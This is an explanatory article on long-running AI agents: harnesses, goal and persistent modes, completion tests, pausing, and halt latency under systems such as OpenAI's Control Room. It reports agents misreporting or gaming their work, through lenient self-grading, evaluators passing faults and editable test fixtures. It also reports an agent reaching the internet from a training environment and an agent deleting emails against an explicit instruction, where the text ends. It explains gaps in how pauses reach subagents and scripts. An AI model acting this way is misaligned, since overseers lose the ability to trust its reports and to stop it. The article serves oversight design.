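# Long-running AI agents that pause, resume and split their work: how they fail and how they are kept under control

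## What a long-running agent is

A long-running AI agent is a language model that works on one assignment for hours, days or weeks, inside software that repeatedly calls the model and carries out the actions it picks. People use these agents mostly to write and maintain programs, and increasingly for research, data analysis and office work. An agent can stop on command and resume later, and it can split its assignment among many other agents that work at the same time. Saved state, restarts and parallel work are old ideas in computing, but it is newer for a language model to decide what happens next, often while nobody is watching.

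### The loop and the software around it

In an agent, a model runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and choosing again. Suppose an office manager tells an agent to renew the contract with the paper supplier. The model can only produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, opens files and sends emails for it. The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of possible actions, and the model chooses to search the contracts folder. The harness runs the search, adds the two file names it finds to the text, and calls the model again with everything so far. The model then chooses to open the newer file, which shows that the contract ends on 31 December. A few rounds later, the harness has emailed a draft renewal to the supplier, and the model writes a message to the manager without requesting another action. That ends the turn, which is one stretch of model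 work, often with many actions. The harness then regains control and determines whether the agent runs again. Settings with names like goal mode and persistent mode change how it does this.

During a turn, the model's only information about the assignment is the text that the harness sends. The maximum length of that text is the context window, measured in tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Long jobs fill even million-token windows. If each action adds *k* tokens, the text reaches *nk* tokens after *n* actions. In the simplest harness, which sends the whole text every time, the model has by then processed roughly *kn*²/2 tokens in total. At 2,000 tokens per action, 500 actions fill a million-token window, and the model has processed about 250 million tokens. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026), an engineer's overview of how companies build these systems, reports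 that performance degrades well before the window is full.

Compaction is one way past the limit. The harness replaces the long working context with a shorter summary, and the model loses whatever the summary leaves out. Osmani reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found compaction insufficient for very long jobs. Its harness ends the session and starts a new one from a structured handoff file. A session here is one continuous stretch of work that shares a single working context. The run is everything that happens under the assignment, from the first instruction to the end, across all its sessions.

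A new session starts blank. Anthropic compares this to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving "with no memory of what happened on the previous shift". So the state of the work has to be stored outside the model, in files or a log. One popular harness that does this, the Ralph loop, is just a short script that takes the next unfinished task from a file, calls the agent with that task and the notes so far, runs the tests, writes down what happened and repeats.

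A checkpoint is a saved record of a run's state from which the harness can continue the run. In Osmani's example, an agent works through 200 documents in four hours, then hits an error on document 201. Without a checkpoint, it has to start again from the first document. The engineer decides how often to save and sets the resume contract, which specifies what a restart will restore.

The last basic part is the subagent, another agent instance with its own context window. An agent can create a piece of work, called a child task, and hand it to a subagent. With forty suppliers instead of one, the main agent could give each contract to a subagent and keep only the forty short results in its own context.

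### Three meanings of "long-running"

Engineers use "long-running" for at least three properties. Osmani's distinction between them is useful because an agent can have one without the others.

Long-horizon reasoning means that a single task has many dependent steps, so a mistake at step ten can spoil step forty. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this with a "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes with 50% reliability, measured by the time a skilled human would need. A model might finish an eight-hour task in forty minutes and a single session, so a long time horizon does not necessarily mean a long running time.

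Long-running execution means the process itself runs for hours or days and may call the model thousands of times. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported more than 30 hours of autonomous coding in internal tests, including a run that produced an 11,000-line chat application. A service that checks a data stream around the clock also qualifies, even if each check takes two steps and doesn't depend on earlier ones.

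An agent has persistent agency if its memory and identity outlast any one task. In Anthropic's Project Vend, for example, a Claude model ran a small office vending business for a month, setting prices and dealing with suppliers. An agent with persistent memory can hold a mistaken belief for months, even if none of its tasks takes more than five minutes.

Pausing and resuming are mostly problems of execution, which the harness is responsible for. A better model has limited effect, because even one that plans perfectly loses its work if the machine restarts and nothing was saved.

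Some runs are mostly idle. If the paper contract needs a director's signature and the director is away for a week, the assignment stays open but no model is running. Osmani describes platforms that pause an agent during such a wait, keep its working memory and pending action intact, and use no computing power until the answer comes. Google's example for its own platform is a sales sequence that takes a week. A run like this costs very little, but the facts it relies on can change while it waits, a problem that an overnight coding job mostly avoids. If the supplier raises its price on day three, the saved state still contains the old price.

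### How long is a run?

Elapsed time is often a poor measure of an agent's run. The paper contract might take nine days, three turns and 100,000 tokens, and have two external effects, meaning changes outside the agent's own saved state. These are the email and the signed renewal. An agent rewriting a program overnight might use 250 million tokens in one eight-hour turn and have no external effect until somebody accepts the new code. An agent can send 5,000 customers a wrong invoice in ten minutes, using few tokens. (All three cases are invented.) Tokens are a fair guide to cost. The number of external effects is the measure to use for damage that restoring a checkpoint cannot undo, though it doesn't reflect how serious each effect is.

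Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* describes a usage bill posted in 2026 by Peter Steinberger, the developer of the open-source agent OpenClaw. Over 30 days, a team of three ran about 100 instances of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. The instances made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens. That is about 2,500 requests per instance per day and 79,000 tokens per request, most of them probably context that the harness was sending again. These totals don't show how long each run lasted, because the 30 days are a billing period that could contain a hundred month-long runs or many thousands of short ones. They also don't include a count of external effects.

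The number of hours an agent has worked depends on how they are counted. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex usage written mostly by OpenAI staff, counts the time an agent is active, including gaps of up to 30 minutes. It leaves out longer gaps because the agent is usually paused or waiting for its user. By this measure, the nine-day contract renewal takes a few minutes. The study also adds up the hours of agents that run side by side, which is how OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of use can run about 71 agent-hours in an average day.

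### Why one answer needs no such machinery

A chatbot in its basic form takes a question, makes one pass through the model and returns an answer. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the change from chat to agents, describes this as stateless processing with no external loop and no persistent memory. The user can immediately fix almost anything that goes wrong. If the connection fails, the user can send the question again without repeating any action, because the chatbot has done nothing outside the chat. The length of one answer limits the cost. The person who asked is also normally there to read the result before acting on it, which is an informal kind of supervision.

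A run of several days loses all of these protections. It outgrows its context window, so something has to decide what to keep. Over enough hours a crash or a lost connection becomes likely, and by then the agent may have sent emails or made payments that a plain restart would repeat. Its cost has no built-in limit. The person who gave the instruction is no longer watching, and the agent's own report that it has finished is weak evidence, since Osmani writes that models "reliably skew positive when they grade their own work".

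People use both chat products and agent products for a mix of conversation and agent work. Johnston and colleagues found that 21.9% of ChatGPT turns in one week of June 2026 used at least one external tool. In Codex, an agent product, the share was only 60.3%, so many turns there were still just conversation.

### How many people use them

The Codex study is the best public evidence on how widely these agents are used. It covers people with personal accounts, people in client organisations and OpenAI's own workers, and it uses automated classifiers so that no researcher reads the messages. Codex's weekly active users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million in early June. Still, fewer than 1% of active personal-account users across ChatGPT and Codex had used Codex in the previous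 28 days, compared with 17.3% of active users in organisations.

More than 10% of Codex users have three or more agents running at once at some point in a given week. About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two overlapping turns in the week studied. Within OpenAI, only 10.7% of users ran one at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point.

Users are also requesting longer tasks. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of personal-account users who sent at least one request for a task that would take a human over eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. A small language model estimated the hours from the text of the conversation, for a 0.1% sample of accounts whose owners had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. On 1,000 programming-contest problems, the model's estimates correlated at 0.65 with the times of the fastest human solvers, which is good enough to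 separate small tasks from big ones but not much more. The share can also rise because people send more requests, since a single long task is enough for a user to be counted. These limitations probably don't account for all of the twelvefold increase.

The main source on the heaviest users is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September about its own research organisation. By mid-August the median researcher there used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices outside customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Total agent runtime was below total human labour until June, but by mid-August it had reached 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting a workday as eight hours. That is about 25 hours of agent runtime per human workday, which could mean three agents per person during office hours or one per person around the clock.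 The ratio measures only how long agents run, so it doesn't show that they did three times as much research.

Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for the research institute Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates growth in the dollar value of OpenAI researchers' usage. The estimate comes from breakpoint fits, which let the growth rate change at certain dates, so the monthly doubling describes only the most recent period. It is not a forecast, since a full year at that pace would multiply usage about 4,000 times.

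### What usage leaves out

These numbers don't measure how often the agents succeed. Failed attempts use tokens too, and an agent that keeps repeating steps without making progress uses more. Growth in use is some evidence that people find the agents worth having, but it is weaker evidence at OpenAI, where staff have no usage limits, than it would be among paying customers.

OpenAI's September post reports that success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. An automated classifier scored the tasks, but only those whose outcome it could establish. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, so an agent left alone overnight, with no skilled person to step in, may not succeed as often.

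Later figures from the company also vary by type of task, which an average over all usage would hide. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

Work that looks complete can also contain errors. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a researcher named Hall who had an agent update an existing paper. The agent gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted the text with little prompting. Hall then paid a graduate student to check everything by hand, and the student found that the agent had missed some of the data and miscoded some of the rest.

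## What keeps an agent working, and what counts as finished

After each turn, the harness uses a continuation rule to determine whether to call the model again. A separate completion test determines whether the job is done. In an ordinary chat, the model runs again only when the user sends another message, and the user judges whether the job is done by reading the answer. In the Ralph loop, a script keeps restarting the agent while the task file lists anything unfinished.

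It is easy to confuse the two tests, because a finished job is the most obvious reason to stop. But a run can also stop because the budget has run out or because the user has typed something, and neither means that the work is done. A typical continuation rule looks like this:

*run again if the job is not complete, and nobody has paused it, and some budget is left, and no message from the user is waiting*

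The harness can check the last three conditions from its own records, but the first requires someone or something to judge the work.

That judgement can go wrong in two ways. If the completion test passes unfinished work, the agent stops too early and reports success. If the test can never pass, the agent keeps going until something else stops it. Codex users have met both errors. Gizmodo's *Nevertheless, OpenAI Persists With New Always-On Agent* mentions complaints that Codex shuts off before finishing its tasks. *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day*, by the software firm Relux Works, reports that the firm had the opposite problem with Codex's goal mode, which restarted the model 0.03 seconds after every turn even when it only had to wait. (The section on runaway resource use covers how much such waiting consumes.) A stricter completion test reduces early stopping but makes endless runs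 more likely, so a harness usually needs a second way to stop.

### Why agents stop early

An engineer at Anthropic described two causes in a March 2026 post about building whole applications without human help. One is "context anxiety", the engineers' name for a model's tendency to start wrapping up as its context nears what it takes to be the limit. It may still have plenty of room, and the work may be half done.

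Compaction doesn't reliably fix this, because the same agent continues and can still start wrapping up. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that the engineers turned to context resets, which start a fresh session from a handoff file. Resets use extra tokens and time, and they work only if the handoff file is complete enough.

The other cause is that agents grade their own work leniently, which Osmani's overview also reports. Anthropic found this worst in design tasks, where no test can settle whether a layout is good, but it also occurred in tasks with checkable results. To fix this, the engineer had one agent do the work and another judge it. The judge is also a language model and starts out lenient, but making a separate judge sceptical proved far easier than making an agent critical of its own output.

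### Anthropic's two harnesses

The harness that Anthropic published in November 2025 mainly addresses the loss of memory between sessions. An initializer agent first breaks a detailed product specification into a list of features. A coding agent then implements one feature at a time and leaves a progress file for the next session. Because the list is saved, the continuation rule can be as simple as the Ralph loop's: if any feature is unfinished, start another session.

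The feature list also helps an agent complete its work, because the agent can't easily overlook a feature still on the list. The list helps much less when a feature exists but doesn't work. Anthropic later reported that applications built with its earlier harnesses often looked impressive but had real bugs when somebody tried to use them.

The March 2026 harness has three agents. The planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a full specification. It avoids technical detail, because a wrong detail would spread into everything built on it. The generator writes the program one feature at a time, in sprints. The evaluator opens the running application in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and checks the database and the program's internal interfaces.

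Before the generator writes any code for a sprint, it proposes what it will build and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviews the proposal. They exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract", which is a completion test for the sprint. The contract for one sprint on a game's level editor had 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator grades the result on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its threshold, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of faults.

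The engineer tried this with Claude Opus 4.5 on a one-sentence request for a 2D video game maker, and gave the same request to a single agent for comparison. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but its central feature, playing the game, didn't work. Characters appeared on screen but didn't respond to input. The three-agent harness cost more than 20 times as much. It planned 16 features over ten sprints and produced a game that the engineer could play, although one level had a wall too high to jump over.

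This comparison is good evidence that a single agent can stop with the main feature broken, but weak evidence of how much the evaluator adds. It used only one prompt, the person who built the harness judged the results, and the three-agent run also had a planner and a far larger budget. A fairer comparison would have given the single agent the same budget for repeated attempts.

The evaluator needed a lot of work too. In early runs it found real faults, then decided they were minor and approved the sprint anyway. It also tested superficially. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgements that a person would have made differently, and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable, and bugs in deeply nested features still got through.

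Newer models made parts of the harness unnecessary. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped showing context anxiety, so the engineer dropped the resets and ran the whole build as one session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also removed the sprints and had the evaluator check the finished build instead of each sprint. The engineer kept the planner because the generator attempted a smaller application without it, and an agent that sets itself less to do can pass its own completion test more easily.

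The engineer tested the simpler version by asking it to build a music production program that runs in a browser. The run took about 4 hours and cost $124, and the generator worked coherently for more than two of those hours. It tested its own work before handing it over, but the evaluator then found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. After another round of building, the evaluator found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Someone glancing at the screen would have missed most of these faults. If the generator had decided when the work was finished, the run would have ended with all of them unfixed.

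Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. That seems right, but it is hard to apply because the user has to know how reliable the model will be on a task it hasn't tried. The tests end with Opus 4.6, so they don't show how much of this harness a later model would need.

### Goal mode

OpenAI added a goal mode to Codex on 30 April 2026. The user types "/goal" and the result they want, such as "Reduce p95 latency below 120 ms without regressing correctness tests". Codex stores the goal with the thread, which in Codex means one conversation and the saved record of the work in it. With an ordinary prompt, by contrast, Codex does the work, reports and waits, according to OpenAI's guide to the feature.

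The continuation rule is unusually well documented, because the code is public. When a turn ends, the harness makes a series of checks, which luna-shi, in *Codex Source Dive (II)*, sets out in roughly this order:

1. The thread is idle, with no other work in progress.
2. No message from the user is waiting. If there is one, it goes first.
3. The goal is active.
4. Codex isn't in Plan mode, in which the model proposes work without carrying it out.
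5. The run is within its token budget and the account's usage limit.
6. The previous automatic turn included some actual work, such as running a command.

If all the checks pass, the harness automatically writes the next input, restating the goal and prompting the model for the next useful step. The sixth check catches a model that keeps generating plans without carrying them out, but not one that runs the same useless command every turn.

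None of the six checks measures latency. Only the third depends on completion, because a goal stops being active when the model marks it complete. The harness therefore applies the continuation rule using the model's judgment of whether the goal is complete.

In Codex's /goal feature, the checks on idleness and budget are code, which the model can't skip, but the demand for evidence of completion reaches the model as text, which it can follow badly. Two descriptions of the feature therefore seem to disagree, though each is partly right. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, called it OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop and thought it worked mainly through two prompts that the harness adds at the end of a turn. luna-shi objects to calling a goal a prompt, since the harness stores the goal's status and how much of its budget it has used, and can restore both after a restart.

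The text requires the model to check a goal against concrete evidence, such as test results or benchmark output, before marking it complete. This is much better than asking a model whether it thinks it has finished. Still, the agent that did the work also weighs the evidence, and OpenAI's guide describes no separate evaluator. Anthropic's experience suggests that lenient grading could return here, especially where the evidence needs interpretation.

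The guide lists four states for a goal. The other two in the table, blocked and usage-limited, come from luna-shi's reading of the code.

| State | Who can put the goal there | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The user or the model by starting it; the user by resuming it | The harness may start new turns |
| Paused | The user, or the system after an interruption | Codex waits for the user |
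| Complete | The model, after checking the evidence | Automatic turns end |
| Blocked | The model | Codex reports the obstacle and waits |
| Budget-limited | The system | The model sums up and stops |
| Usage-limited | The system | The model sums up and stops |

Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal. There is a good reason for this division. An agent that could clear its own goal could end a difficult job by deleting it, and an agent that could resume itself could undo the user's pause. (What a pause reaches while an action is under way is the subject of the next section.)

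To enforce the budget, the harness notes the token count when a turn begins and adds the new usage after each action. At the limit, it sends the model a message telling it to start nothing substantial, summarise the attempts and the evidence, name any obstacles and suggest the next step. The goal's status is then budget-limited, not complete. In luna-shi's example, latency has fallen from 180 ms to 130 ms when the budget runs out, but the target was 120 ms. If the harness recorded only that the run had ended, a user with twenty runs to check might never notice that the target was missed. The final total can somewhat exceed the budget, because the harness counts an action's tokens only after the action and because the summary itself uses some.

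### Persistent mode

In late August 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI was adding a "Persistent mode" to Codex's public code. *AI开始自己“找活干”？* (2026), an account of that report by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, describes the mode as a setting in the menu where users choose how much computation the model may spend on thinking. With it on, Codex would keep working until put to sleep, whereas existing modes stop after some minutes or hours, even if the task isn't finished.

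Completing the task ends the run in goal mode but not in persistent mode. A file in the code, headed "proactivity", instructs the agent to create follow-up tasks for itself after answering the user's request. The agent can choose these tasks using past conversations and what it knows about the user, and continue them across sessions. It can also message the user without being asked, but only sparingly.

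An unsigned blog post, *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI*, gives a closer reading of the instructions. The agent wakes, checks whether anything has changed, acts if there is something to do and goes back to sleep. While work is active it wakes every one to three minutes, and it lengthens the interval when progress is slow. Before each sleep it saves the goal, the recent status, the criteria for completion and the time of the next check. This sleep is a short wait with an alarm set, whereas the user puts the agent to sleep to stop it.

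The post illustrates this with an invented case. An agent repairs an unreliable test, then waits for a shared server to run all the tests on the new code. Two minutes later the tests are still running, so it does nothing. On a later check they have failed. It reads the logs, finds that a network fault caused the failure rather than its repair, and waits again. When everything has passed, it tells the user, adds that the same file contains two similar weaknesses, and asks whether to fix them.

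It has to ask because the instructions limit what persistence allows. "Persistence does not broaden that scope", they read, where the scope is whatever the user has already authorised. According to 凤凰网科技, the agent also needs the user's approval before it changes anything outside the user's own system. These are sensible limits on the kind of action an agent may take. They don't limit the amount, so an agent could give itself a hundred follow-up tasks, all of them permitted and none of them wanted. (The section on drift deals with scope that grows in this way.)

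The blog post usefully compares background agents by who decides when the agent next runs and who decides what it works on. For an ordinary scheduled task, a person decides both. In goal mode, the agent decides when to run next, and a person decides what counts as finished. In persistent mode, the model decides both when to run and what to work on. But if the user has asked the agent to keep watching something, the instructions forbid it to end the job early. That makes sense for monitoring, but it leaves the job with no completion test, so only the user or a limit can end it.

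It is doubtful whether models are good enough at choosing their own work. *Fix the Code, Set Its Own Alarm, Watch CI* cites ProAgentBench, a benchmark built from more than 28,000 real events, on which the best accuracy at judging whether to step in at a given moment was 64.4%. An agent that wakes every two minutes makes that judgement 720 times a day, although most cases will be easy because nothing has changed. The post also describes ChatGPT Pulse, a daily briefing that kept returning to matters users had settled weeks before. OpenAI retired Pulse in June 2026 after nine months. The post says such weaknesses are the deeper reason why OpenAI hasn't switched the mode on, but this is a guess. OpenAI confirmed to WIRED that it was testing the feature and had no immediate plans to release it. Its head of core product, Thibault Sottiaux, said that the company explores many things in its public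 code.

There is no sign of a release under that name since then. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of OpenAI's announcements, lists none between 27 October and 18 November, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists none between 21 September and 30 October. Those records leave out Codex's command-line releases in September and most of October, so they could have missed an earlier, less publicized release.

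OpenAI has, however, released something similar. On 29 September it introduced "dots", which it describes as always-on agents that make progress between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects it to apps and defines what it may do alone. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) says a dot can suggest next steps or complete them, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. Dots look a lot like persistent mode for people who don't write programs, but neither account connects the two, and dots may work quite differently underneath.

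### "Below 120 ms" and "improve the system"

The completion test works best with the latency goal. OpenAI's recommended version requires p95 latency on a checkout benchmark, the time within which 95% of requests finish, to fall below 120 ms while the correctness tests keep passing. The job is done once both conditions hold. A result of 135 ms doesn't count, however much effort the agent has spent, and neither does 110 ms with a failing test. If the benchmark won't run, the agent has to report that, because it has no evidence of whether the goal has been met.

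Even this goal has weak points. One is noise. Suppose that the true figure is 122 ms and that measurements scatter around it with a standard deviation of 3 ms. A single measurement then has about a 25% chance of coming in below 120. An agent that measures after every small change and stops at the first pass has about a 94% chance of "succeeding" within ten measurements, even if none of its changes made any difference:

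1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

Requiring three passes in a row cuts the chance to under 2% for any given set of three. The guide advises users to state in the goal how to handle an unreliable benchmark.

The tests also protect only what they cover, so an agent could get below 120 ms by removing a checkout step that no test checks. The fullest version of the goal in OpenAI's guide allows Codex to use "the checkout service, benchmark fixtures, and related tests". The fixtures are the data the benchmark runs on. If "use" includes editing, the agent can change the files that determine whether it has finished, so a careful user would make the fixtures and tests read-only.

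A measurable goal doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop. If no permitted change can get the service below 120 ms, the completion test will correctly fail every time. The guide therefore recommends a condition for giving up, under which the agent reports what it tried, what blocked it and what it would need to continue. The budget is there in case the agent doesn't recognise that it is stuck.

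"Improve the system" fails in a different way, because it has two opposite readings. If any improvement counts, the agent can tidy one function and stop. If the system has to be as good as possible, the agent never stops, because there is always something left to improve. The harness can't detect which reading the model is using, and the model could switch between turns.

One option is to replace measurement with graded judgement, as Anthropic's engineer did in an earlier experiment on web design. The engineer replaced the question "Is this design beautiful?" with four criteria: overall design quality, originality, craft and functionality. A separate evaluator scored each version and the generator tried again, for 5 to 15 rounds and up to four hours. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. A phrase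 about "museum quality" in the criteria also made the designs look more alike.

The scores didn't show when to stop either. In one run, the ninth version of a website for a fictional museum was polished and predictable. The tenth replaced it with a 3D gallery that visitors could move through, which the engineer considered a creative leap. A rule that stopped at the first polished version would have missed it, and nobody could have known at round nine whether another round would help. A limit on the number of rounds is a reasonable way to end a run like this, as long as nobody takes reaching the limit as evidence that the design can't be improved.

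Another option is to break the work into parts with their own checks. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* recommends a plan with small milestones, each with acceptance criteria and commands to verify them, and a rule that the agent must repair a failed milestone before going on. For research, the completion test can apply to the report instead of the result. OpenAI gives the example of reproducing a finance paper whose original random seeds and training data aren't available. Exact reproduction is impossible, so Codex could never truthfully report that it had met the goal "reproduce the paper". A better goal is to attempt every headline result and report which ones Codex reproduced, which it only approximated and which it couldn't check.

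The last option is to set a narrower goal. Instead of "improve the whole system", the guide suggests making the checkout tests pass on the current branch without changing how the public interface behaves. An agent can verify that, but it is a much smaller job, and the system could still be slow and hard to maintain afterwards. Whoever writes the goal has to decide whether passing those tests is what they wanted.

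## Pausing: what a stop command stops

A pause is a command from outside the model that suspends a run and keeps its state for later. In Codex's goal mode, for example, the user types "/goal pause", and the harness starts no further turns until the user resumes. People also use "stop" and "pause" to mean several other actions, which leave the run in different states.

| Kind of stop | Who may issue it | What survives | What starts the run again |
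|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The user or the system | The saved state and the goal | The user resumes it |
| Interrupting a turn | The user | The conversation and the results of finished actions | A new message, or the continuation rule |
| Waiting for approval | The harness under a rule, or the agent by asking | The saved state and the pending action | A person's answer |
| Sleeping until a set time | The agent or a schedule | The saved state and the alarm | The alarm |
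| Cancelling | The user | Logs and changed files | Nothing |
| Killing the process | Whoever controls the computer | Whatever is already on disk | A restart of the program |

In OpenAI's goal mode, interrupting a run also pauses its goal. Otherwise, the interrupted thread would be idle with an active goal, and the continuation rule would start the next turn if budget remained.

A sleeping agent starts again without anyone's permission, but from outside it looks like a paused one, since no model is running in either case. A user who finds an agent idle may therefore wrongly assume it has stopped. The user can make the same mistake about an agent waiting for approval, because the harness may be holding back one action while the agent's other work goes on.

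Killing the process makes the operating system end the harness at whatever point it has reached, possibly halfway through writing a file. The assignment stays open, so if another program restarts the harness automatically, the run may carry on from its last checkpoint.

None of these stops undoes anything. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a higher standard, under which people can halt or redirect an agent at any time and undo what it has done. It makes whoever controls the execution environment responsible for reversing the agent's effects where necessary, which is hard when the effect is an email that somebody has already read.

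### Following one pause through the system

Suppose that an agent is renewing forty supplier contracts with the help of eight subagents, and the office manager presses pause at 2 p.m. (The case is invented.)

A stop command is easiest to handle when the main model is halfway through writing a draft. The harness closes the connection and discards the text, losing only the tokens already used.

One subagent has just made a tool call (a model's request for the harness to carry out an action) to email a signed renewal. The harness passed the email to the mail server a fifth of a second before the stop command arrived, so the email goes out. Slow actions are harder to handle. If a payment takes 20 seconds to confirm, the harness can stop waiting for confirmation, but the bank will still process the payment. The saved state then contains a payment request with no result, and an agent that resumes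 from it may pay twice (the next section explains how).

Twenty contracts are still in the queue. The harness can stop handing them out, which works if there is only one queue. If each subagent has already taken two contracts onto its own list, freezing the central queue leaves 16 contracts in progress.

The agent has also set an alarm for 3 p.m., when a supplier promised to reply. If the alarm is stored in the harness, the harness can suspend it. If the agent used the computer's own scheduler, the alarm will go off an hour into the pause and may start a new session. The best protection is for the harness to check the run's status whenever anything tries to start a turn.

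Each subagent runs in its own loop, so pausing the main agent doesn't pause the other eight. The harness should first block the creation of new subagents, then list the existing ones and pause each. If it makes the list first, it will miss any subagent created after the list but before the block.

Finally, the agent has put a script on a rented server to send suppliers a reminder every hour. The script doesn't call a model, so cutting off the model doesn't affect it. The harness can end the script only if it recorded where the script is running and has permission to stop it.

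OpenAI's guide to goal mode explains what a pause does to the goal. It doesn't cover whether "/goal pause" also stops tool calls in progress, timers or subagents.

### Why harnesses wait for a safe boundary

A safe boundary is a point where no action is half done and the saved state matches what has happened outside the agent. Codex uses the gap between turns as its boundary for continuing a goal. Other harnesses may use the gap between actions.

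If an agent stops partway through converting a database, it may leave some records in the old format and the rest in the new, so neither the old nor the new version of the program can read them all. Letting the agent finish the conversion before pausing could be safer, and it also makes the run much easier to resume.

The price is delay, which can be much longer than the typical action. Suppose that 95% of an agent's actions take 2 seconds and 5% take 10 minutes, such as running a full set of tests. The average action lasts about 32 seconds. But a pause that arrives at a random moment will probably land in one of the long actions, because they take up most of the time. If *L* is the length of an action and the actions follow each other without gaps, the average wait is

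E[*L*²] / (2 E[*L*]) ≈ 18,004 / 63.8 ≈ 282 seconds

or nearly five minutes. If the harness waits for the end of the turn instead, an agent on an eight-hour turn could take all night to stop. That is tolerable for a user who wants to save money and useless for one who is watching files disappear.

A common compromise in computing is to stop a program in two steps. The system first tells the program to finish what it is doing and save its state. If the program is still running after a deadline, the system ends it by force, even if that causes damage. The right deadline depends on whether a half-finished action would be worse than several more complete ones, and the answer is different for a database conversion than for a mass mailing.

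### Halt latency

Halt latency is the time between a stop command and the last action taken after it. For many agents working at once, the number of further actions is

*actions after the command = workers × actions per second × halt latency*

Suppose 200 workers each act once every 10 seconds, and the halt latency is 35 seconds. If every worker continues for the full 35 seconds, they take 200 × 0.1 × 35 = 700 further actions. If they stop at times spread evenly over that period, the total is about 350.

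A single agent working at the same rate would take three or four further actions, which a person could check by hand. How serious 700 further actions are depends on what the workers are doing. If they are reading documents, they waste some tokens, but if 2% of their actions are emails to customers, the company has to explain 14 emails sent after the stop command.

The 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, whose stop system for research is the best documented at a large AI company. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and can cut off their access to models. After a decision to stop or pause a job, its model output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers the same system. A Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), says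 that the stop takes effect in the inference infrastructure, where the models run, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the job's identifier. When the job next requests output from a model, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it doesn't. The engine stores permissions for a short time to avoid looking them up on every request, so a stopped job can keep receiving answers until its stored permission expires. OpenAI is working to reduce this delay to zero.

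The system also fails closed, so if Control Room breaks down, the engine rejects requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. The disadvantage is that one fault can halt a lot of research. OpenAI has applied this rule to all research jobs that use its frontier models and is extending it to others.

The 35-second limit applies only to model output in research inside OpenAI. It doesn't cover someone who pauses a goal in Codex, because the company's public services have separate shutdown arrangements. Without output an agent can't choose another action, but an action chosen in the 34th second may finish after the limit, and the hourly reminder script would keep running. The halt latency of a whole run can therefore exceed 35 seconds even when Control Room works as described.

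There can also be far more than 200 workers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on Navier–Stokes, a famous mathematics problem. At the invented rate of one action every 10 seconds, 10,000 agents would take 35,000 more actions in 35 seconds.

Halt latency is measured only from the moment a person or monitoring system gives the stop command. An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how much time can pass before then. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in one of OpenAI's training environments reached the internet. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it manually about two and a half hours after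 the alert.

About 162 minutes therefore passed between the first query and the end of the run, and the 35 seconds for the final step would be 0.4% of that. Making that step faster would hardly have changed the outcome. A reliable automatic stop, or someone with the authority to end the run as soon as the alert arrived, would have saved almost all of the time.

Slowing the agents down while people decide can limit the damage during such a delay. The Singapore Consensus recommends graded controls that range from throttling and pausing to isolation and full termination. The 200 workers in the example would take 12,000 actions during a ten-minute discussion at their normal rate, but only 1,200 if the harness cut the rate to a tenth. Throttling also interrupts less work if the alert is false, so staff may be more willing to use it early.

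### The agent that went on deleting email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue told it to do nothing until instructed, but it started deleting emails anyway.

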